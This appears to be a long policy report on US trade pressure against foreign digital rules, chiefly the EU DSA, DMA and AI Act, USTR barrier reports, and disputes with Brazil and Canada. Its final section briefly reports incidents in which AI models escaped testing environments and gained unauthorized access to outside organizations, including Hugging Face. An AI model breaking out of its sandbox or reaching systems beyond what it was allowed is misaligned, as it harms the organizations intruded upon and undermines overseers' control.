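- Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate
- Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index in Britain
- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, the leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse

Rubio accused them of organizing efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions. He used a provision of immigration law that lets him exclude foreigners whose presence could seriously harm US foreign policy.

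Visa bans are not trade measures, so they fall outside the six-level scale, but the government did carry this one out, unlike most of its threats. Breton's case is also useful evidence about motive. As commissioner for the internal market, he was responsible for both the AI Act and the DSA, and the government punished him over the DSA. Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, called him a mastermind of the DSA and brought up a letter he had sent Elon Musk about content on X.

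### The Google fine and the investigation that has not appeared

The Commission announced the €890 million fine on July 23, 2026, two days after news of the House members' letter. It gave Google 60 days to comply or face further fines (冯). A Google spokesman said the company had worked hard to comply with the DMA and appreciated the administration's engagement.

Greer protested the same day in a USTR statement, saying that the EU's fines on Google added up to more than 2% of the EU budget, a larger "contribution" than many member states make. The July fine was under half a percent of one year's budget, which is roughly €190 billion, so he must have added up fines from several years. He also complained about a state-backed loan to the aircraft maker Airbus and said that real dialogue needed "a ceasefire".

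This statement involves AI indirectly. The two DMA measures that Greer called forced technology transfer concern Google's Android system and its search engine. They appear to result from proceedings that the Commission opened in January 2026. One was about giving rival AI assistants the same access to Android phones as Google's own assistant, Gemini, and the other was about sharing search data with competitors, possibly including chatbot companies. Greer was therefore objecting to a European rule that affects AI products, but the Commission was trying to help Google's competitors, and neither measure requires anyone to assess a model's dangers or report an incident.

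Trump went further the next day. He wrote that the US was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe, that the penalties "will be entirely reversed", and that he expected a substantial tariff as soon as possible, as Superville and Binkley (2026) report in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*. Only the Commission or the EU's courts could reverse a European fine. In the same post he wrote "We will immediately initiate a 301 Investigation", quoted in Reuters' *Trump says US to launch EU probe over 'illegal' Google fine*.

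It is not clear whether the promised Section 301 case on EU digital rules was ever opened. No formal notice of one has turned up. On July 27, TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026) described USTR's formal procedure as still pending, with its scope undefined. EY's *Trade Talking Points* (2026), a summary of trade measures up to August 6, covers the forced labor tariffs on the EU but no digital investigation. Elvis Nilsson's account of US-EU trade disputes on December 1 includes chip machines, excess manufacturing capacity and steel, but no digital case.

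USTR had most likely not opened the case by early December, since four months after Trump's post there is no trace of a docket or a hearing. A notice could have escaped all of these writers, but a Section 301 case is hard to miss. When USTR opened its excess capacity investigations on March 11, it requested consultations the same day. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reports that more than 1,070 written comments and nearly 140 witnesses followed. A case against the DMA would have drawn at least as much attention, with Google, Apple and Meta on one side and the Commission on the other.

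There is therefore no notice that could name the AI Act. Trump complained about fines, and Greer about the DMA and Airbus. The dispute stands at level 4, a threat of retaliation, and the threat does not mention AI safety duties. If USTR publishes a notice, its list of practices will be the best single piece of evidence on whether Washington has begun to treat the AI Act like the DMA.

USTR may have held back for several reasons. It was still talking to the Commission about the DMA, and a threat can be more useful in talks than an investigation with deadlines. It also had other ways to put tariffs on the EU. In November it proposed a 15% tariff on European goods because of excess manufacturing capacity, naming cars, chemicals and pharmaceuticals as the sectors most affected. The administration could use those tariffs as leverage over digital rules without having to cite the rules as the justification.

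If it did act, even one extra percentage point of tariff on all EU goods would come to about €5 billion a year, more than five times the fine, because the EU sells more than €500 billion of goods a year to the United States. Car and chemical companies would face much of the cost. Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist quoted by 冯, thought Section 301 was turning from a trade dispute tool into a general economic weapon.

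If he is right, the AI Act has no special protection. Still, the timing of the threats suggests that fines on American companies prompt them. Trump's threat of September 2025 came one day after a fine on Google, USTR's December post came less than two weeks after the fine on X, and Trump's July announcement came one day after another fine on Google. A safety law that has not yet cost an American company any money lacks that trigger. The first large AI Act fine would be a better test of his view than anything that has happened so far.

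The EU and US may be converging on AI for now. Scott (2026), who ran workshops on transatlantic digital policy, writes in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* that they are gradually moving closer on AI governance and children's online safety, while political rhetoric hinders cooperation. He traces much of the European distrust to the dispute over Greenland in early 2026, not to technology.

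### Brazil: an investigation without the AI bill

The US has escalated further in response to Brazil's rules. On July 15, 2025, USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into digital trade and electronic payments, along with preferential tariffs, anti-corruption enforcement, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation.

Six days earlier, Trump had written to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, threatening a 50% tariff and telling Greer to open the case. He complained about the prosecution of his ally Jair Bolsonaro, the former president, and about Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. He cited both grievances again at the end of July, when he used his emergency powers to add 40 percentage points to the existing 10% tariff on many Brazilian goods. Content rules therefore contributed to a real tariff, at level 6, though it is impossible to say how much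 they mattered compared with Bolsonaro's trial. The Supreme Court's decision of February 2026 removed the legal basis for that tariff, but not for the Section 301 case.

In its opening notice USTR made four main complaints about Brazil's digital policies:

- Brazilian courts had secretly ordered American platforms to remove posts and suspend political critics.
- A Supreme Court ruling from June 2025 exposed platforms to liability for what their users post, even where no court had ordered them to remove it.
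- Brazil restricted transfers of personal data to other countries too broadly.
- The government favored its own electronic payment service. This means Pix, an instant transfer system that the central bank launched in 2020 and that competes with American card companies.

The AI bill, PL 2338/2023, is not among them. It would ban some uses of AI and regulate others according to risk. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks would have to assess and reduce those risks, and serious incidents would have to be reported to the authorities. The bill would also make developers pay copyright holders for material used in training, which American companies might well dislike more than the safety duties. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025.

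USTR could have included the AI bill in its notice. The Senate's text had been public for seven months when the case opened, and the notice already covered a mix of grievances. USTR may have left the bill out because the Chamber had not voted on it, although in 2020 it investigated digital taxes that were not yet final. The notice shows only USTR's initial objections, not whether it added the AI bill in its June 2026 determination.

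The omission is still fairly strong evidence of USTR's priorities in mid-2025. USTR had a favorable legal setting, a president who wanted action and a bill with safety duties it could have cited, but it wrote about social media and payments instead.

### Canada: streaming levies, and no AI law to attack

Canada's Online Streaming Act became law in 2023. In 2024, the country's broadcasting regulator used it to require foreign streaming services with at least C$25 million a year in Canadian revenue to pay 5% of that revenue into funds for Canadian and Indigenous content, including local news. The regulator expected the payments to total about C$200 million a year, but a Canadian court paused them in December 2024 while streaming companies challenged the requirement.

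The levy resembles a digital tax, but the money goes to film, music and news producers instead of the treasury. American companies object that they would be paying for their competitors' programs, sometimes through funds they could not draw on themselves. Canadian officials answer that domestic broadcasters have supported local content for decades, often at much higher rates, and that streaming services compete for the same viewers.

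The US raised the Online Streaming Act in the review of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, the trade pact that replaced NAFTA. The three countries had to hold a first joint review in July 2026 and decide whether to extend the agreement. Greer told Congress in December 2025 that the problems Canada would have to resolve included the Online Streaming Act, its dairy policy and the Online News Act, which makes large platforms pay news publishers. This is a demand in a trade negotiation, at level 3.

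The agreement lets Canada protect its cultural industries even where doing so would otherwise break its terms, but it also lets the US respond with measures of equivalent commercial effect. Canada can therefore keep the levy if it accepts such a response. On that reading, a US response worth about C$200 million a year would be within the rules, but one worth several billion would not.

The review has produced no similar complaint about a Canadian AI law, mainly because Canada had no such law. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have put duties on high-impact AI systems, but the bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. When Greer gave his list to Congress eleven months later, Canada had no frontier safety duties in force. The lack of complaints therefore doesn't show whether Washington would tolerate such a law.

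A future Canadian law could conflict with the agreement's source code rule, which bars Canada from demanding access to an American company's source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling software in the country. Regulators may still ask for code in a specific investigation or inspection. A duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident would probably be allowed, since neither requires the developer to hand over code. A rule requiring every developer to hand over its training code before release would be much easier for USTR to challenge.

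## What USTR's annual barrier reports say about AI laws

USTR has objected to the EU AI Act in each of its last three NTE reports, the yearly lists of foreign trade barriers. Its 2024 objection was about source code, not safety duties. The evidence on the 2025 and 2026 entries comes from summaries by trade groups, law firms and campaigners, not from USTR's own text. These summaries show that USTR listed the Act, but not which provisions it criticized. In 2026 USTR also objected to AI policies in five other places, mostly because they favored local companies.

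### Source code in the 2024 report

USTR's *2024 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers* has two sentences on the AI Act in its 30-page chapter on the EU. After describing the proposal, USTR complains that drafts of the Act "neglect to provide strong, consistent, and transparent protection schemes" for proprietary information in source code that companies must disclose to the authorities. The entry appears under intellectual property, which also includes a much longer complaint about protected names for cheese and wine.

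Source code is a program as its developers write it, and a competitor who obtained it could copy years of work. In 2021, the European Commission proposed letting authorities demand the source code of a "high-risk" AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, if they needed it to check that the system followed the rules. The proposal also told officials to keep the code confidential. USTR presumably thought this protection was too weak or too vague.

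The complaint is somewhat relevant to safety rules, because a regulator may need to look inside a system to check whether its developer has described it honestly. The final Act lets the Commission request source code when it evaluates a general-purpose model. But the EU could meet USTR's objection with stricter confidentiality rules, without dropping any duty to assess risks or report incidents.

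EU negotiators agreed in December 2023 to add duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the European Parliament approved the final text on March 13, 2024. USTR published its report on March 29 without mentioning these duties. The omission is weak evidence, since the report covers 2023 and the negotiators reached their deal only in the last month of that year.

### A shorter report under Biden

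USTR kept the AI Act entry in a report that it cut unusually heavily. Trade Representative Katherine Tai said she was returning the report to its "stated statutory purpose" and that every government has a sovereign right to govern in the public interest, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *USTR National Trade Estimate Report Released* (2024). The report covered 59 markets, down from 64 the year before, according to *Trade Barrier Report Shrinks as Businesses Fret* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The number of country chapters with a subheading on data localization (rules that make companies store data inside the country) fell from seventeen to three.

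USTR also dropped the DMA, the EU's data protection law and laws that make platforms pay for news, according to Public Citizen's *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*. Public Citizen is a consumer advocacy group that has long criticized the NTE report for treating public interest laws as trade barriers.

In the foreword, Tai's office accepted that countries may adopt measures for "legitimate public purposes", but it warned that a government might use such a purpose as a pretext and left itself an exception for those cases, depending on the facts. An AI safety law that exempted a national champion would be an obvious candidate for that exception.

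American business groups objected strongly to USTR's approach. The US Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable and more than a dozen other groups signed the National Foreign Trade Council's *Joint Association Memo on 2024 NTE Digital Trade Barrier Report* (2024), which argued that the approach would reduce exports and jobs and let other countries shape the rules of digital trade. CCIA, the computer and communications trade group, complained that USTR had "in the past" identified the DMA and the AI Act, so the AI Act was apparently in the report before 2024. CCIA wrote as though USTR had since dropped the AI Act, although two sentences about it remained.

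It isn't clear why USTR kept those sentences when it dropped the DMA. They may be left over from an earlier edition. Tai's office had withdrawn US support for source code protections in digital trade talks at the World Trade Organization in October 2023, so its complaint about source code five months later is odd. Or USTR may have treated the disclosure of trade secrets as an ordinary intellectual property problem, separate from the argument over how to regulate technology companies. In the same section, USTR noted that the EU's Data Act requires companies to share data that may be protected as trade secrets.

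### Length and tone

In its 2024 report, USTR wrote about 70 words on the AI Act, about 250 on digital taxes in the EU, and slightly more on network usage fees, even though the Commission had already decided not to go ahead with the fees.

Tone is harder to compare. USTR criticized the AI Act drafts in its own voice but attributed criticism of the DSA to "U.S. stakeholders", which makes the AI complaint look firmer. But USTR reported raising EU plans for cloud security certificates at the World Trade Organization, and it reported no such step on the AI Act.

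USTR wrote only that it "continues to monitor" the truce with Europe on digital taxes. It had approved tariffs over those taxes less than three years earlier, so this wording doesn't show that it minded source code access more. The verbs in these reports seem to depend on the state of negotiations at least as much as on how strongly USTR objects.

### The 2025 report and NetChoice's summary

Under Trump, USTR put the DMA back in the report. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, welcomed the change and published a comparison of the two editions, *Trump's USTR Puts America First* (2025). NetChoice wrote that the new report "introduces" the AI Act as "a new compliance burden".

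This is only half right. The EU finished the law in 2024, so USTR could not have listed it in final form earlier, but it had already criticized the drafts. NetChoice also says the 2024 report covers problems with data transfers under the EU's data protection law, but the digital trade section of that year's EU chapter deals only with taxes and network fees. NetChoice's phrase about a compliance burden is therefore poor evidence of what USTR wrote.

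Melinda St. Louis, who directs Public Citizen's trade program and is a critic of USTR's report, confirms in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (2026) that USTR listed the AI Act in 2025. Neither she nor NetChoice identifies the provision, so the burden could come from the Act's hiring or copyright rules as easily as from its safety duties. None of the duties on general-purpose models had taken effect when USTR listed the Act, so a complaint about them would have concerned expected costs.

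St. Louis recalls that Trump held up a copy of the 2025 report when he announced his reciprocal tariffs on April 2 and called it a "special book". *Statement from ACT* (Reed, 2025), released the same day by a trade group for app developers, called the report "a roadmap for enforcement priorities". But the administration calculated most of the new tariff rates from trade deficits, so a country did not face a higher rate for having its AI law listed in the report.

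### The 2026 report: subsidies and procurement

The 2026 edition runs to 534 pages, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Points to Platform Law as Korea's Trade Barrier* (2026). According to St. Louis, who gives the fullest account of its AI entries, USTR again listed the EU AI Act and added AI policies in five other jurisdictions, "largely to oppose attempts at developing local AI ecosystems". She names three of the five: Japan, for subsidies, and South Korea and Ecuador, for how their governments buy technology. The *Q1 2026 U.S.-Korea Trade, Investment, and Diplomacy Ledger* (2026) from KEI, a Washington institute that studies Korea, also describes procurement of AI infrastructure as a new complaint.

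| Report | Jurisdiction | Policy | Complaint | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | EU | Drafts of the AI Act | Drafts "neglect to provide" protection for disclosed source code | Source code access | USTR's text |
| 2025 | EU | AI Act | "Compliance burden" (NetChoice's phrase) | Unclear | NetChoice, St. Louis |
| 2026 | EU | AI Act | Listed as a barrier | Unclear | St. Louis |
| 2026 | Japan | Subsidies for domestic AI capacity and infrastructure | Support for local industry | Subsidies | St. Louis |
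| 2026 | South Korea | Government buying of AI infrastructure | Domestic procurement norms | Procurement | St. Louis, KEI |
| 2026 | Ecuador | Government buying | Domestic procurement norms | Procurement | St. Louis |

None of the complaints with a known subject concerns a safety duty, copyright or the content that AI systems produce. The only complaints whose subject is unclear are the two most recent entries on the AI Act, the law on the list most likely to draw an objection to safety duties.

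The new entries are conventional trade complaints. If a government buys its AI infrastructure only from domestic companies, American suppliers lose sales whether or not the country regulates AI safety. The entries also fit USTR's general description of a trade barrier. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* lists the examples USTR gave in 2026, which include measures that protect domestic products from foreign competition or artificially stimulate exports. A duty to publish a safety plan does neither. USTR could still object under its wider definition, which covers any policy that distorts or undermines fair competition, but it would have to explain how such a duty does that.

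AI is also a fairly small part of the digital complaints, which grew mainly in older subjects. St. Louis counts 34 jurisdictions with rules on cross-border data flows in the 2026 report, up from 27 in 2025. She counts nine with digital competition laws, eight with digital taxes or equivalents, and six with rules that make platforms share revenue with news or local content producers. Six jurisdictions, including the EU, have entries on AI, but most of those entries are about industrial policy.

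The industry's reaction also suggests that the report contains no strong new attack on the AI Act's safety duties. When USTR published the report on March 31, CCIA (2026) welcomed its criticism of digital taxes, platform regulation, data localization and cloud restrictions, local content quotas and payments for news, but did not mention AI safety rules. CCIA's members include Google, Amazon and Meta, all of which train large models, so it would probably have publicized such an attack. USTR did not mention AI in its own announcement either, and instead praised its reciprocal trade agreements.

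USTR may also have changed little in the AI Act entry. An opinion piece in Financial News (2026), a South Korean newspaper, described much of that year's language as copied from the previous report. The writer saw a more aggressive tone in one change, from "competition policy" to "anticompetitive practices". But USTR had already used "anticompetitive practices" as a category name in 2024, so the change could just be an edit for consistency.

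### What the Public Citizen count measures

Public Citizen's *Map*, an interactive guide to the digital policies that USTR criticized, found such policies in 76 countries in the 2026 report, up from 65 in 2025. Public Citizen counts AI regulations among them, "including safeguards imposing transparency and accountability measures".

The count is good evidence that USTR now objects to digital policies in more countries, but it provides very little information about AI safety. A country counts once if USTR objects to anything digital there, so one with a data storage rule and no AI law counts the same as one with a strict AI law. The map separates complaints by subject (it shows five policy areas for Pakistan), but the total of 76 combines them. Even the AI category mixes safety duties with other AI rules.

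The number is also puzzling because the 2026 report covers only 63 markets. The likely explanation is that some chapters cover groups of countries, such as the EU and the Gulf states, and Public Citizen counted at least some of the members separately. If it counted all of them, a single EU law could account for 27 countries. USTR's choice of which countries to cover also affects the map, because a country it leaves out will not appear there, whatever its laws require.

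Public Citizen's phrase about safeguards is the closest any of these summaries comes to reporting an attack on safety duties. But the phrase doesn't specify a law or provision, and "transparency" in an AI law could mean labels on chatbots as easily as published safety plans. Public Citizen would have strong reason to publicize a US campaign against AI safety duties. When St. Louis examined the entries in more detail, she found mostly subsidies and procurement.

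### What the industry groups asked for

Public Citizen also sees "a direct throughline" from industry demands to Trump's trade agenda. American trade groups did ask USTR to act on AI. The clearest request came from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group skeptical of much technology regulation. It asked USTR to treat the AI Act as a significant barrier in the 2026 report, along with the DMA, the EU's data protection law, investment screening, and draft rules on cybersecurity certification and space activities.

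ICLE claimed that each of these laws imposes, or is likely to impose, more than $100 million a year in direct costs on major American technology companies. The estimate is rather blunt because it applies the same floor to an AI law and a draft law on space. It also measures compliance costs, not the lost business USTR asks about, and a company can spend a lot on compliance without losing any European sales.

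Other groups were less specific or had other priorities:

- The Consumer Technology Association asked USTR to address measures on "critical and emerging technologies", and gave AI as its example.
- The National Foreign Trade Council's *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025) covered a vast range of barriers, with roughly 16 pages on the EU and 18 on India.
- CCIA gave the DMA a prominent place in its list of European barriers. CCIA's *2025 Digital Trade Barriers in the EU* (2025) calculates that five of six gatekeepers and 21 of 22 affected services are American. Those figures match the Commission's first designations in 2023, before it added Booking.

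CCIA (2024) complained that the US-EU technology council had avoided "contentious issues", including the AI Act, and urged USTR to stop avoiding them. In January 2026, CCIA (2026) warned that foreign rules threatened the "economic viability of U.S. AI exports". It made that warning in a filing for the Special 301 report, a separate annual review of intellectual property protection. The filing complained of discrimination "under the guise of IP", and safety duties would have been outside its scope.

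The AI Act appeared in USTR's 2026 report, as ICLE had asked. But USTR had already criticized the Act in 2024, when it was ignoring many of the same groups on the DMA, so the listing alone is weak evidence of their influence. The DMA is a better example, because USTR dropped it, the trade groups protested, and a new administration restored it. Even then, a match between an industry complaint and a USTR entry doesn't prove that the complaint caused the entry, since these groups complain about so many policies that some matches are likely anyway.

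The groups got another chance when USTR opened comments for the 2027 report on September 14, 2026, and CCIA filed on October 28. Between those dates, ITIF published *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath 2026), one of the more direct attacks on the Act from an American think tank. Nagrath argued that the Act falls hardest on American companies because they are the EU's leading suppliers of AI models and systems. She warned that compliance costs and fines could deter investment and help China catch up. Her criticism covered the duties on general-purpose models, although she noted that the strictest requirements apply to high-risk uses.

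Nagrath proposed that Europe simplify its rules and cooperate more closely with Washington. Five weeks later, she and Balbontin filed ITIF's comments for the 2027 report. The comments call for a Section 301 investigation of the EU's "unfair trade practices" but do not give the AI Act its own heading.

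## The EU AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models

The US government has objected directly to frontier safety duties at least once. In April 2025 its diplomats in Brussels asked the EU to pause the AI Act, or at least fix a draft code of practice on how developers should test their largest models and manage the risks. The EU published the code that July with its main safety duties intact, and began enforcing the underlying rules in August 2026. American officials have complained about the Act since then, but there is no public sign that they have threatened tariffs over its safety duties.

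### What the Act requires of the largest models

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The AI Act requires every developer of such a model to document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. As Nagrath points out, these rules bind any company in the world whose models reach users in the EU.

The heavier duties apply only to models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not capable enough to qualify. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold.

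The developer of such a model must then:

- evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

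The code of practice turns these general duties into procedures. A developer that signs the code writes a safety framework, which sets out how much risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report on the risks it found and how it dealt with them. Most of this information goes to the regulator, and the developer has to publish summaries only where they are needed to reduce systemic risk.

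The code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

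The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

### Fines and enforcement powers

The Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A developer with €30 billion in revenue could be fined €900 million, about the same as the DMA fine on Google that led Trump to promise a Section 301 investigation. The Act's fines are therefore large enough to cause a similar dispute, even though the DMA and the DSA allow higher percentages.

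The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists in the meantime. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

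Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to make changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also take a model off the European market, which could easily cost a developer with many European customers more than a fine.

### The protest of April 2025

Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the code in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants. They released a third draft on March 11, 2025, and planned to finish by May 2 (Kroet, in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

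On April 25, Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments that month to oppose adopting the code as it stood. A Commission spokesman confirmed that the letter had arrived.

The US request went well beyond the code. MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice* describes a démarche, a formal approach from one government to another, in which the US wanted the EU to pause the AI Act or at least correct the code's flaws. The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, a Bloomberg report based on a person familiar with the letter, says the US Mission to the EU called the code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the phased introduction of the entire Act unless it dealt with American concerns.

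The Mission's complaints covered both safety and copyright. The letter is not public, so it is hard to tell how much weight the Mission gave to each point.

The safety complaints were about outside testing and the handling of risk. The March draft would have required developers to get an independent assessment before releasing a model with systemic risk, with some exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. The Mission argued that the draft went beyond the Act, and it had a reasonable case on outside testing. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, but its preamble mentions outside testing only as one option alongside internal testing. But a developer has an interest in finding its own model safe, so an outside check would make the evaluation more credible.

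The Mission's other complaints concerned copyright and training data. The March draft called for developers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether web data collected by others had been gathered in line with copyright holders' wishes. This rule is about who controls and gets paid for training material. It would make just as much sense if AI models posed no severe risks, so the Mission's objection to it doesn't show how the Mission views safety duties.

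The letter is a diplomatic protest, level 2 on the six-level scale. No account of it mentions a threat of retaliation, though European officials may have inferred a threat because Trump had announced new tariffs on most of the world earlier that month. Still, the US asked for a pause in the whole law, which is a large demand for a letter about a voluntary code.

### What changed before the final code

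The Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks late. The drafters had shortened it considerably but kept most of the safety content.

| Subject | Draft of March 2025 | Final code of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of safety commitments | 16 | 10 |
| Outside evaluation before release | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | The same |
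| Other risks, such as those to fundamental rights | Largely optional | Signatories must consider them when looking for systemic risks |
| Web data collected by others | Reasonable efforts to check copyright compliance | No such commitment |

The drop from 16 safety commitments to 10 was smaller than it looks because the drafters merged several of them. For instance, they moved whistleblower protection into a broader commitment on assigning responsibility for risk within a company. A developer can skip outside evaluation if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty. The final text is, if anything, stricter than the draft on risks to fundamental rights.

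The clearest concession was on copyright, where the drafters removed the check on other people's data. They did this after the American letter, which covered copyright. But developers had also been lobbying against the copyright rules, while publishers and other copyright holders thought the rules were too weak. Kroet reports that two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, said large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code and enjoyed "structural advantages" in the drafting. The Commission replied that all participants had the same opportunities.

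There is no good evidence that the US government caused any particular change. The delay is weak evidence too, since an AI Office official told Kroet that participants had asked for more time to comment. If the letter had an effect, it was probably greater on copyright than on safety, because outside evaluation stayed in the code. The EU also went ahead with training data disclosure. Two weeks after publishing the code, the Commission issued a template for the public summary of training material that the Act requires. Larger developers have to list the top 10% of web domains, ranked by how much content they took from each.

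### Who signed

Most of the leading American developers had signed the whole code by the beginning of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI, the French developer that USTR later threatened with fees, had also signed it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. It still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright requirements, but without relying on the code to prove it. The company thus accepted outside evaluation and incident deadlines while rejecting the rules on copyright and documentation. That makes it harder to argue that the safety duties are what American developers mind most.

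Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in February 2025 that Meta would not sign the version then on offer. He confirmed the refusal in July, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Mission's complaint was very similar. Meta had taken its position two months before the letter, so the government may have taken the argument from industry, though several companies and lawyers were making it at the time.

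The change of government in Washington did not seem to drive companies away from the code. The AI Office official told Kroet in the spring of 2025 that American companies were "very proactive" and that Trump's return had not changed their attitude. The official was responsible for the code and so had an incentive to say this, but the signatures a few months later supported the claim.

### What US officials have said about the Act

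Before the letter, at an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" and that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. His broad attack on regulation clearly included safety rules, but the European laws he criticized by name were the DSA and the EU's data protection law.

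In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, complained about American companies being "forced" to sign the code. This is the closest a senior official has come to attacking it in public. Companies aren't literally forced to sign, since Meta refused and xAI signed only one of the three chapters, but they are under real pressure. The Commission has said that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, and companies know that it can also fine them.

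By 2026 the US emphasis had moved to the DMA. In April, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said that removing the DMA would solve "90 percent of issues" with the EU. He was obviously not giving a calculated figure, but his remark implies that the AI Act, the DSA, digital taxes and everything else make up only a tenth of the issues. That fits the trade record, since the joint statement of August 2025 left out the AI Act and the steel offer was mainly about platform rules.

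The US still complains about the Act, which appears in USTR's 2026 list of trade barriers, but none of the later statements repeats the Mission's specific objections to outside testing and risk assessment. Officials may have lost interest in those objections after the largest American developers accepted the code, or they may be raising them privately.

### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus, which postponed many of the rules for "high-risk" systems such as hiring software. Those rules apply whatever the size of the model behind the system.

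| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems sold on their own | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

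The new dates come from 高, who adds that companies with systems already on the market got four more months, until December 2, 2026, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The amendments made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The EU therefore did not delay the frontier safety duties. The US had asked for a pause in the whole Act, and the EU postponed the part that affects the widest range of businesses, many of them European. More than 40 European companies had publicly asked for a two-year delay in July 2025, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. These reasons are enough to explain the postponement without American pressure, although that pressure may have contributed.

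There is good evidence that the EU weakened the AI Act, but very little that it gave way on frontier safety.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has used its new powers to question American model developers, but as of early December 2026 it had not fined any of them or formally opened a case. It sent its first requests for information on August 24, three weeks after the powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

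The questions show which duties the Commission cares about. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She wanted to know:

- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
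- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it

The Commission is now asking companies about outside evaluation, a subject of the American protest. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright, so fewer companies received the safety questions than the widely reported figure of 30. The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). That geographic spread would make it harder for USTR to show that the Commission had singled out American companies.

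Such a request is a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). If a company ignores it, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering.

Two summer incidents have made enforcement more urgent. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment during security tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

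Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that it was "high time" for these developers to get their house in order. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On October 9 the Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss of control.

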